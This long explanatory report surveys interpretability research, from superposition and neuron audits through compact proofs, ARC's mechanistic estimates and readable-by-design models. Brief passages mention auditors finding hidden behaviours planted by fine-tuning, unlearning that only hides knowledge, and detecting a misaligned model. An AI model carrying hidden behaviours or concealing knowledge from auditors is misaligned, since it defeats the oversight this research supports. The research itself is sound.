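Most results so far are partial. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found groups of activations, each tied to one direction of movement, that represent the plan for every square of the board. Several of the network's mechanisms resemble parts of a classic algorithm that searches from both ends of a problem. This is a lot to know about a trained network, but a buyer could not use it to work out how often the network will fail.

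### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious place to start is a single unit, or neuron. Researchers show the network many inputs, collect the ones that activate the neuron most, and look for what these have in common, but often they seem to share nothing. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. The most famous example, in the early image classifier InceptionV1, responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Anthropic (2022) reported that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to match a single clear feature.

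The leading explanation has been superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* defines a network in superposition as one that represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and keeping these directions nearly perpendicular. The features have to be sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) illustrates the idea with two neurons that carry five concepts. The concepts are placed around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and the activations of the two neurons (which may be negative here) are the coordinates of a point. To test for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's coordinates and adds the results. This gives 1 for the concept that is present, 0.31 for its two neighbours on the circle, and −0.81 for the other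 two. If the layer then subtracts 0.31 and applies a ReLU, only the concept that is present gives an output above zero. But if two concepts that are not neighbours occur together, their activations add up to a point in the direction of the concept between them, so the layer detects that absent concept and misses the two that are present. The scheme works as long as such combinations are rare. A researcher who looks at either neuron alone will see it respond to several unrelated concepts.

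If features are directions, researchers have to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. From a list of activations a, it computes a much longer list of feature strengths z and tries to rebuild a from them:

z = ReLU(Wa + b),  â = Dz + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise |a − â|² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ). The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. Each column of D is then a candidate feature, which a person or a language model labels by looking at the inputs that activate it. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer in a replacement network. Researchers then trace which features feed into which, and switch some off to see whether the behaviour changes. The part of the network that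 they hold responsible for a behaviour is a *circuit*. *On optimism for interpretability*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes these as the field's current methods and reports interpretable circuits in both language and image models. Researchers need to test separately whether a circuit found in a replacement network matches what the original computes.

Enthusiasm for feature maps had faded by 2024 and 2025, according to *The Story So Far*. Methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models, and teams that mapped the same model got different results.

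### A return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped establish the superposition account, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly wrong. He says the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and round shapes suppress it. He attributes most apparent mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related side-meanings as it develops. One language-model neuron responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also blames old designs. Almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 was readable, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

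For language models, his evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his estimate that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main job. (A neuron has two poles because its activation can be positive or negative.) About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an earlier project of his at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but *I Can See Everything* (2026) points out that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, reporting that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons now appear to have one main meaning. The tests still differ, because in 2023 a neuron counted as interpreted only if an automatically written description accounted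 for more than half of the variation in its activity.

Work at Anthropic supports part of the claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an open Llama model activates on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but both times the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact.

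Labelling every neuron would not explain how the neurons act together. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told reporters that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that a complete picture will be hard to guarantee. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Larger models may have more readable neurons, but an account of any one prediction has to combine many more of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

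### Turning an explanation into a proof

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps to prove something about the network's overall behaviour. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

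Gross and colleagues first reverse-engineered one network by the usual methods. An attention head in a transformer gives every item in the sequence a share of the weight and passes on the weighted mixture. This network's one head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so the largest number in the sequence usually dominates. The head then copies the mixture to the output, where the largest number gets the highest score. The order of the sequence hardly matters, since average accuracy stayed practically the same when they deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on position.

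They then used this account to design proofs. Each proof strategy consists of a program that computes a minimum accuracy from the weights, and a mathematical argument that the program can never overstate the accuracy of any network of this design. The number of operations the program performs stands for the length of the proof. Among 102 strategies, these show the trade-off:

| Strategy | What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
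|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing about the inside | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | the separate paths through the network | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | the whole account of attention and copying | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, cruder sums | the same, with looser bounds on added terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Gross and colleagues showed that if the network is right on every simplified version of a sequence, it is right on the sequence itself. This cuts the work about four-million-fold and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The sub-cubic proof avoids checking every triple by treating small numbers as a group and assuming the worst about them. It relies on the finding that attention depends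 almost entirely on the size of each number.

All these proofs concern the same networks, which are right 99.92 percent of the time. The lower figures reflect gaps in the explanation, because attention follows the simple rule only almost exactly, and the proof has to allow for the difference. In networks that followed the rule more closely, a proof of the same length gave a tighter guarantee. Understanding the networks allowed much shorter proofs, but with weaker guarantees, and brute force becomes impractical once inputs are longer than a few numbers.

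### Why small unexplained errors ruin a proof

The greatest obstacle Gross and colleagues found is what they call structureless noise. An explanation captures the main pattern in the weights but leaves a small remainder that looks random. Since a proof has to hold whatever the remainder does, it must assume that all the leftover errors push in the harmful direction.

Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 numbers, each off by 0.001 in either direction. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically off by about 0.03. A proof that uses no information about the directions has to allow for an error of 1. The next layer adds up many such totals, so the error the proof must allow for grows again, while the real error may stay small.

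This happened even in a network with one layer. Its attention scores come from a product of several matrices (tables of weights), and one simple pattern in that product is about 620 times stronger than the next. Approximating the whole product by that pattern leaves little error. Approximating each matrix separately takes less computation, but the proof must then allow for the leftover errors combining in the worst way. The resulting error limit is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the guaranteed accuracy drops to almost nothing. In a related case, one strategy guaranteed 63 percent accuracy, while a version with a cruder limit on a single remainder guaranteed about three correct answers in a million.

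The allowance can grow in many more places in a deeper network. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the noise cancels, and they suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. ARC, which funded their project, has taken this approach.

### An explanation as an estimate

In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that test the ambitious view. *AlgZoo* also proposes that explaining a network means estimating its loss, or roughly its accuracy, by deduction from its weights rather than from sampled inputs. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate.

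In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. He illustrates the rule by estimating the share of whole numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 that do, sampling puts the share at 52 percent. A mechanistic estimator would start from a reason to expect an even split and correct it only for the numbers checked, moving the estimate from one half by just 20 parts in 2³⁰. If the starting assumption is wrong, the estimate could be terrible. ARC replies that any such failure has a cause, which someone can find and add to the estimate.

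ARC judges estimates by two standards. The practical one is error for a given amount of computation, compared with random sampling. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling on average, if it receives suitable advice about the network's structure, and calls this the matching sampling principle. The other standard, surprise accounting, is meant to detect full understanding and measures surprise in bits. A check that was equally likely to pass or fail adds one bit, and a coincidence with a chance of 1 in 2¹¹ adds 11. The total includes every surprising fact that the explanation relies on, plus whatever the explanation leaves surprising about the network's accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

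#### Ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC works through reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and should give the position of the second largest, which here is simply the smaller one. It has two hidden units and 10 weights. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1, in which the procedure is easy to follow. Call the hidden units p and q:

after x₀: p = ReLU(x₀), q = ReLU(−x₀)

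after x₁: p′ = ReLU(−p + q + x₁), q′ = ReLU(p − q − x₁)

scores: p′ − q′ for the first position, q′ − p′ for the second

Since p − q always equals x₀, the second line simplifies to ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is then x₁ − x₀, which is positive exactly when x₀ is the smaller number.

The trained network's weights have the same signs, after a rescaling that leaves the output unchanged, but their sizes do not match perfectly, and the network makes about one error in 13,000. To explain why it makes so few, ARC divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges. Within each wedge, the second score minus the first equals c₀x₀ − c₁x₁ for some positive c₀ and c₁. In four wedges, knowing whether c₀ or c₁ is larger is enough to show that every answer is right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. In these wedges, c₀ and c₁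 agree to about one part in 2¹¹, so the network switches its answer along a line tilted slightly away from the true one. The network errs on inputs between the two lines, which make up about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹ of all inputs, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

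The surprise adds up as follows:

| What ARC had to check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of 10 weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients nearly match in two wedges | about 22 |
| What is still surprising about the accuracy | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

Matching those coefficients probably took some optimisation during training, so ARC thinks that 40 bits plausibly equals the optimisation that went into the network, and is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. ARC infers this amount and does not measure it. The size of the weights sets a firm upper limit, but ten weights stored at 32 bits each would allow 320 bits, far more than 40.

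The method is close to brute force, because ARC went through the wedges one by one. The number of such regions grows exponentially with network depth, so a list of checks would soon contain more bits than the weights. The list would then fail as an explanation under surprise accounting, even if every line were correct.

#### Thirty-two parameters, and 432

The next network has 32 parameters and finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5 percent accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries among the weights to avoid checking every region separately. The resulting estimate was about as good as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands the network fully, though it is less confident here. The analysis was good enough to build an improved version by hand, which is right 99.99 percent of the time.

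With ten numbers, 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, progress stalled. This network is 95.3 percent accurate, and ARC could work out what five of its hidden units do. Two of them together keep track of the largest number so far. If their values are u and v, then on reading a new number x they become approximately

u′ = ReLU(u + v), v′ = ReLU(x − u − v)

For the sequence 1, 4, 2, the pair goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then (1, 3), then (4, 0), and its sum is always the largest number so far. Other units hold the largest number in the sequence when one recent entry is left out. This helps because leaving out an entry changes the maximum only if that entry was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network with 22 hidden units that reaches 99 percent.

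But the trained network differs from the hand-built one. Most of its other 11 units have dense connections that do not separate into small groups, and ARC could not match them to units in its own design. ARC also did not account for the error in all the approximations. It therefore had a description of part of the network and no estimate of the network's accuracy, which anyone can measure in moments by running the network. ARC set the problem as a public challenge and said it would regard an estimate that matches sampling as a major research breakthrough.

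At least one reader has made progress. Martin Keane found that when the largest number comes before the second largest, the pattern of units that switch off is different for each gap between the two, but he wrote that he did not fully understand the picture. No person or AI system seems to have published a solution by early December 2026. A language model can easily perform the task that this network learned, so ARC considers understanding the small network practically a precondition for understanding the language model.

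### Better luck with random weights

ARC has done much better with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for ordinary layered networks with random weights. Given the weights of one such network, the method estimates the network's average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it.

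The method tracks distributions instead of individual inputs. For example, if a unit's input follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, the average of its ReLU output can be calculated without sampling as σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The method computes the means and correlations of each layer's activations from those of the previous layer. For more precision, it adds higher-order quantities called cumulants, which describe how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

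On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the mechanistic estimate beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Wu and colleagues also proved, for a simplified class of activation functions, that the advantage grows in proportion to the network's width when the required error is small enough. The advantage was also larger for rarer events. This matters for guarantees because a tester needs about a billion samples, on average, to see a failure with a probability of one in a billion, whereas a mechanistic estimate can be made without observing a failure.

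Trained networks are harder than random ones because training puts structure into the weights, and a method that assumes randomness will miss it. ARC plans to detect the structure as training adds it and pass it to the estimator as advice. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". It also accepts that the finished weights may never be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, reverse-engineering them would be hopeless, which is why ARC wants to watch the training process itself.

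Even a successful estimator would give a weaker guarantee than a proof. Instead of assuming the worst about the unexplained parts of a network, it would presume that they do not combine in a way that makes the estimate wrong, and a certificate would have to state that presumption. The estimator might also do little for comprehensibility. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability", because the aim is an algorithm that produces good estimates, whether or not a person can follow them.

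### Complete understanding or useful understanding

Researchers disagree about whether full understanding of a network is worth pursuing. Pragmatists in interpretability study large models directly, accept partial explanations, and judge a method by whether it helps with a definite task more than the alternatives do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) takes this approach. It selects neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output, with no further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer the models' behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours introduced by fine-tuning, and helped show that most of the tested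 "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appear only to hide it.

For a developer with a model to release, such results are more useful today than a complete account of 10 parameters. A neuron that reveals a hidden behaviour shows that the behaviour exists, but an auditor who finds no such neuron may have missed a combination like the one in Nanda's example. A guarantee that a component hides nothing depends on such negative findings being reliable. Nanda accordingly called the neuron results "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Chris Olah of Anthropic, one of the field's founders, has raised the possibility that a large part of a network is unobservable "dark matter", according to *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

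Cammarata draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. He compares the work to a crossword, in which each answer constrains its neighbours, and argues that it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out a vague concept such as deception from a mass of unexplained neurons. He also suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms directly might be most of what the field needs, and labels only this suggestion highly speculative. ARC shares the goal but thinks the ambitious researchers have started in the wrong place, by doing too much partial work on enormous models and too little complete work on slightly complicated ones. The 432-parameter network supports ARC's view, because the field has not managed to explain it even though it is about a thirtieth of the size of a single collision-avoidance network, which verifiers now handle routinely.

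Christiano defends the ambitious programme because the pragmatic methods may stop working, and he puts the chance of this happening before broadly superhuman AI at 20 to 30 percent. An auditor may detect that a powerful model is misaligned and still have no good way to repair it, whereas an explanation of why the model behaves well in training could predict where it will stop doing so. His own plan requires that every computational phenomenon have a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. It also requires that finding the explanation be not much harder than finding the phenomenon was, to which he gives less than even odds. Overall he gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and expects that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

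## The case for models that are comprehensible by design

Reverse-engineering starts from a network that nobody built to be understood. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that when the stakes are high, developers should instead train models that people can read directly. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that explaining opaque models after training is likely to perpetuate bad practice in courts and hospitals.

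An explanation produced afterwards is in effect a simpler model of the original. If it matched the original on every input, it could replace it. Otherwise it misdescribes some decisions, and the person affected cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. With a readable model, people read the model that produces the answer. A reviewer could go through a short list of learned rules much as an engineer goes through the hand-written rules of TCAS. Vidal and Ferry quote Rudin's line that "understandable models have understandable flaws", meaning that the rules may still be bad, but a reviewer can understand what is wrong with them.

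*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed around low-stakes problems such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a few errors do little harm. Its example of a high-stakes mistake is Google's decision during the 2018 California wildfires to replace the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with another company's proprietary model. The paper expresses doubt that such decisions ever require an opaque model, and criticizes most practitioners for never trying to build a readable one.

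Another argument is that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing pushes a network's internals to divide into meaningful parts (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). Two networks with the same accuracy can yield contradictory explanations for the same input. Fixing the form of the explanation before training removes some of this arbitrariness.

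### How readable models produce an answer

A rule list is a series of if-then rules checked in order, and the first one that applies determines the decision. A lender's list might be: if the applicant made more than three late payments, refuse; otherwise, if income is above $40,000, approve; otherwise, refuse. A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. Both are readable only when they are short, so developers look for *sparse* versions with few rules or branches.

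A generalised additive model draws one curve for each input and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The curves can be splines (smoothly joined pieces of simple polynomials), combinations of small decision trees, or small neural networks. Take an invented loan model with four inputs and β₀ = −1.0, which approves a loan if the total is at least zero. For one applicant it gives:

| Input | Applicant's value | Contribution | Lowest point of the curve |
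|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in two years | 0 | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| Yearly income | $48,000 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Debt as a share of income | 30% | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Years in current job | 6 | +0.4 | −0.3 |

The total is −1.0 + 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.0, so the applicant gets the loan. If the curve for late payments is at −0.9 for two late payments, the same applicant with two late payments would score −0.4 and be refused. Someone who has looked at all four curves has seen the whole model. However, because each curve depends on only one input, the model cannot account for heavy debt mattering less for people with high incomes. Lipton's warning about the flu model also applies here, because a curve's shape can depend on which other inputs the developers included.

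A concept bottleneck suits inputs such as photographs, whose raw numbers mean little to a person. One network estimates a set of named concepts, and a second step, often a weighted sum, computes the answer from those estimates alone. A model that identifies birds might use wing colour and beak shape as its concepts. If it misjudges the beak shape, a user can see the error, correct that value and recompute the answer. Training requires labels for the concepts as well as for the answers.

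Only the second step is readable, because the first is still an ordinary network. A concept can also carry more information than its name suggests, a problem called leakage. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, the number labelled "sports" also encodes gender. The weighted sum would correctly show how much this number affected the answer, but a reader who trusted the label would misunderstand why it did.

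### The cost in accuracy

For tables of data, Rudin's side relies on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models often predict almost equally well. A developer can therefore choose a simple one with little or no loss of accuracy. The inputs in these tables, such as income or number of prior offences, mean something on their own, and a few of them often carry most of the information. Vidal and Ferry cite a study which found that opaque software for predicting reoffending was no more accurate or fair than the judgement of people without expertise. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues note in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) that additive models made of small neural networks have achieved competitive accuracy on tables.

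The Rashomon effect doesn't guarantee that any of the good models is simple, so developers have to check in each case. With p inputs there are 2ᵖ subsets to choose from, and finding the best linear model that uses a limited number of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the 3-SAT puzzles described earlier. But Vidal and Ferry report that general-purpose solvers could find provably best models with hundreds to a few thousand inputs by 2016, and that a 2026 method using graphics processors handles up to 100,000. If an exact search doesn't find a good enough model, it can still show that no linear model of the chosen size fits the training data better, so the developer knows that the poor fit comes from the model's form and not from the search.

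An accurate model of images or language has to combine its inputs over many layers, because the brightness of one pixel is almost no evidence of whether a photograph contains a dog, and the effect of a word depends on the words around it. A short rule list or a sum of separate curves cannot combine inputs this way. Developers who want a readable language model therefore have to impose some readable structure on a deep network.

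### Language models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit therefore has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many units.

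To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the network frozen at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models with the same overall prediction error. Removing a circuit while leaving everything else intact severely damaged performance on its task.

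The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies that mark's type to the place where the string has to end.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The full model did make this mistake, which the original task had not revealed, and so did dense models of similar ability.

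These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Interpreting each of three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, even though Gao and colleagues had picked tasks that looked simple. They had not found a way to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it infeasible to train a frontier model by this method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is more hopeful because enlarging a sparse model can improve both its ability and its readability, but doing so does not reduce the extra computation required.

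Gao and colleagues examined selected tasks, which leaves open how much of such a model is readable overall. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, sampled individual nonzero weights. They set each weight to zero, recorded where in the text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 percent of the weight's effect, and restoring it only everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent. The rule also had to hold up on text that the language model had not seen.

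About 15 percent of the sampled weights in the model from Gao and colleagues had a short description that passed the test, compared with 10 percent in another sparse model and 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the surviving weights still had no such description. Some of them have effects too small to measure reliably. Among the weights with larger effects, about a quarter passed. The test is also modest, since passing requires knowing only when a weight matters, not what it does.

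Small models may also be readable partly because they do so little. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses five-layer models trained on simple stories. Their neurons track syntax, characters' states and basic storytelling conventions, but models of this size are too small for abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

### A concept layer in a larger model

The company Guide Labs has built a concept bottleneck into Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues automatically tagged more than a trillion tokens of training text with some 33,000 concepts. They placed a concept layer between the transformer and the final output layer, where it divides the transformer's activations h into three parts:

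h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of labelled concepts, u is a weighted sum of unlabelled concepts that emerged in training, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible next token is also a sum of three parts. A user can therefore list how much each concept added to the score. In the finished model, each prediction uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts.

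The penalty is far smaller than for weight-sparse models. The concept layer accounts for about 4 percent of the parameters. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 to 67.3 percent for six open models of similar size from 2023 to early 2025. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the concept layer from that of less training. In experiments on smaller models, Madsen and colleagues compared versions with and without the layer and concluded that the penalty does not grow with scale.

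The explanations are limited, mainly because the layer covers only the last step. It can show that a concept such as medication pushed the model towards a word, but not how the transformer identified that concept as relevant, so Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is understandable. The contributions of the concepts and ε always add up exactly to the score, because ε is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. Concepts accounted for about 88 percent of the size of the scores, and ε for the rest. But this figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so the share that a person could read may be much lower.

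Users who can see a model's concepts cannot necessarily use them to fix its mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested concept adjustments in Steerling-8B and other internal methods in an ordinary language model, using medical tasks, and concluded that such methods could not correct the models' errors.

### Simple models can raise hard questions

Even where readable models are accurate, the case for them depends on their simple form making questions about them easy to answer. A person can follow one decision through a decision tree in seconds. But a regulator may ask about every decision the tree could make, and theorists have studied how much computation it takes to answer such questions.

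Some questions about a decision tree are hard for a computer to answer. Suppose part of a loan application is missing. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) proves that it is NP-hard to determine whether the application can be completed so that the tree approves the loan and no change to any single detail would reverse the approval. Checking one completed application is easy, but the number of possible completions doubles with every missing yes-or-no answer. Many other questions can be answered quickly, such as whether the tree would ever approve a married applicant without children. On trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 350 inputs, a program by Arenas and colleagues answered 60 random questions of the faster kind in 0.2 seconds on average, and never took more than 2.5 seconds.

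A more familiar question is why the model gave a particular answer. One precise reply is a *sufficient reason*, a set of inputs whose values guarantee the answer whatever the other inputs are. The path through a tree always supplies one, but it may be longer than necessary. If a tree first asks about income, then asks about late payments on both branches and decides on that alone, the path mentions income even though income has no effect. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compare this and other questions across models with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "fast" means that a method exists whose running time grows moderately with the size of the model, and "hard" means that nobody knows a fast method for all cases and most theorists believe none exists:

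| Question | One decision tree | One linear model | Many of either, combined by vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs guarantee the answer? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | hard | fast | harder still |
| How few inputs must change to reverse it? | fast | fast | hard |
| With these inputs fixed, how often does the answer stay the same? | fast | hard | hard |
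| What is an input's Shapley value? | fast | hard | hard |

A Shapley value scores an input's importance by averaging its effect over all combinations of the other inputs that one might already know. One question is fast to answer for trees but hard for linear models, and another is the reverse, so a developer choosing between them has to consider what people will ask as well as which form is more readable.

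The last column matters because developers often combine models to gain accuracy. Even two linear models can be hard to analyze together. Suppose one outputs "yes" if a weighted sum of the inputs is at least 1,000, and the other outputs "yes" if the same sum is at most 1,000. If the combined model outputs "yes" only when both do, the sum must be exactly 1,000. Finding out whether any input achieves this is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. For a small number of combined trees, however, several kinds of explanation remain fast to compute.

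Additive models also give mixed results. To check whether some inputs guarantee a loan whatever the others are, one needs the lowest point of each remaining input's curve. If an input can take only a few values, a computer can try them all. If the curve is a spline, school calculus finds the lowest point of each piece. But when a neural network computes the curve, the number of bends can grow exponentially with the network's depth. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that the check is hard for such curves when inputs vary continuously, and they put models whose curves are boosted trees in the same group.

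Their results also show that the difficulty of computing Shapley values depends on the type of output. If an additive model outputs a number and its inputs are independent, an input's Shapley value is just its contribution minus its average contribution. If the model outputs yes or no, an input matters only when it changes whether the total is above zero. That depends on all the other inputs, and the calculation becomes hard even for splines.

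Fairness raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the curve for an applicant's sex moves the total by only 0.1. It changes a decision only if the other contributions can bring the total close enough to zero, and when inputs take discrete values, checking whether this is possible can again amount to a subset-sum problem. But in a readable model, the developer can see the curve and remove it, so that sex has no direct effect on the decision. Other inputs may still act as proxies for sex.

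These results describe the worst case for a computer, so they are weak evidence about whether a person understands the model. A loan officer may be satisfied with the path through a tree and never need the smallest sufficient reason. But the results do undermine the idea that a readable form is itself a guarantee, since some properties of the model may still take a great deal of computation to establish.

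### Cheaper proofs for neural additive models

A developer can choose a model's form partly because it reduces the computation needed for proofs. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues demonstrate this for neural additive models, in which each curve is a small network. Their method finds a smallest sufficient reason, as the loan example illustrates.

Changing an input can lower the total by at most its present contribution minus the lowest point of its curve. That maximum is 4.0 for late payments, 1.8 for income, 1.0 for debt and 0.7 for years in the job. The applicant's total is 2.0, so approval is safe as long as the maximums for the inputs allowed to change add up to no more than 2.0. Starting with the smallest, we can let years in the job and debt change, which together lower the total by at most 1.7. Adding income would raise that to 3.5. Holding late payments and income at their present values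 therefore guarantees approval, and holding any single input is not enough.

The usual method for neural networks also frees inputs one at a time, but without this ranking. If it starts with income, it uses up 1.8 of the available 2.0 and cannot free anything else. It then reports three inputs, none of which can be dropped on its own, even though a smaller set would be enough.

With neural curves, nobody can simply read off the lowest points. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN brackets each one and narrows the brackets until it can rank the inputs. A binary search through the ranking then finds the explanation, with a number of checks on the whole model that grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. For a general network, finding a smallest explanation can take a number of checks that grows exponentially. The table compares the new method with the usual one, which here frees the inputs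 in an order based on the model's sensitivity to them:

| Data | Average inputs in explanation: new method | Usual method | Average time: new method | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 16.3 | 36 s | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 | 3.8 | 133 s | 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home-equity credit) | 5.6 | 9.5 | 318 s | 250 s |

The new method was much faster on two of the data sets and slower on the third, where it still gave shorter explanations. Each proof covers changes within a set distance of the applicant's actual values.

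People usually read these models by plotting each curve from sampled points, and the same experiments show a weakness in this approach. When Bassan, Elboher and colleagues replaced each verifier check with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, explanations took only five to seven seconds, but the verifier could confirm just 31 percent of them on the credit data and 25 percent on the home-equity data. A narrow dip between two samples can reverse a decision, so someone who has studied every plot may still be wrong about what guarantees the answer.

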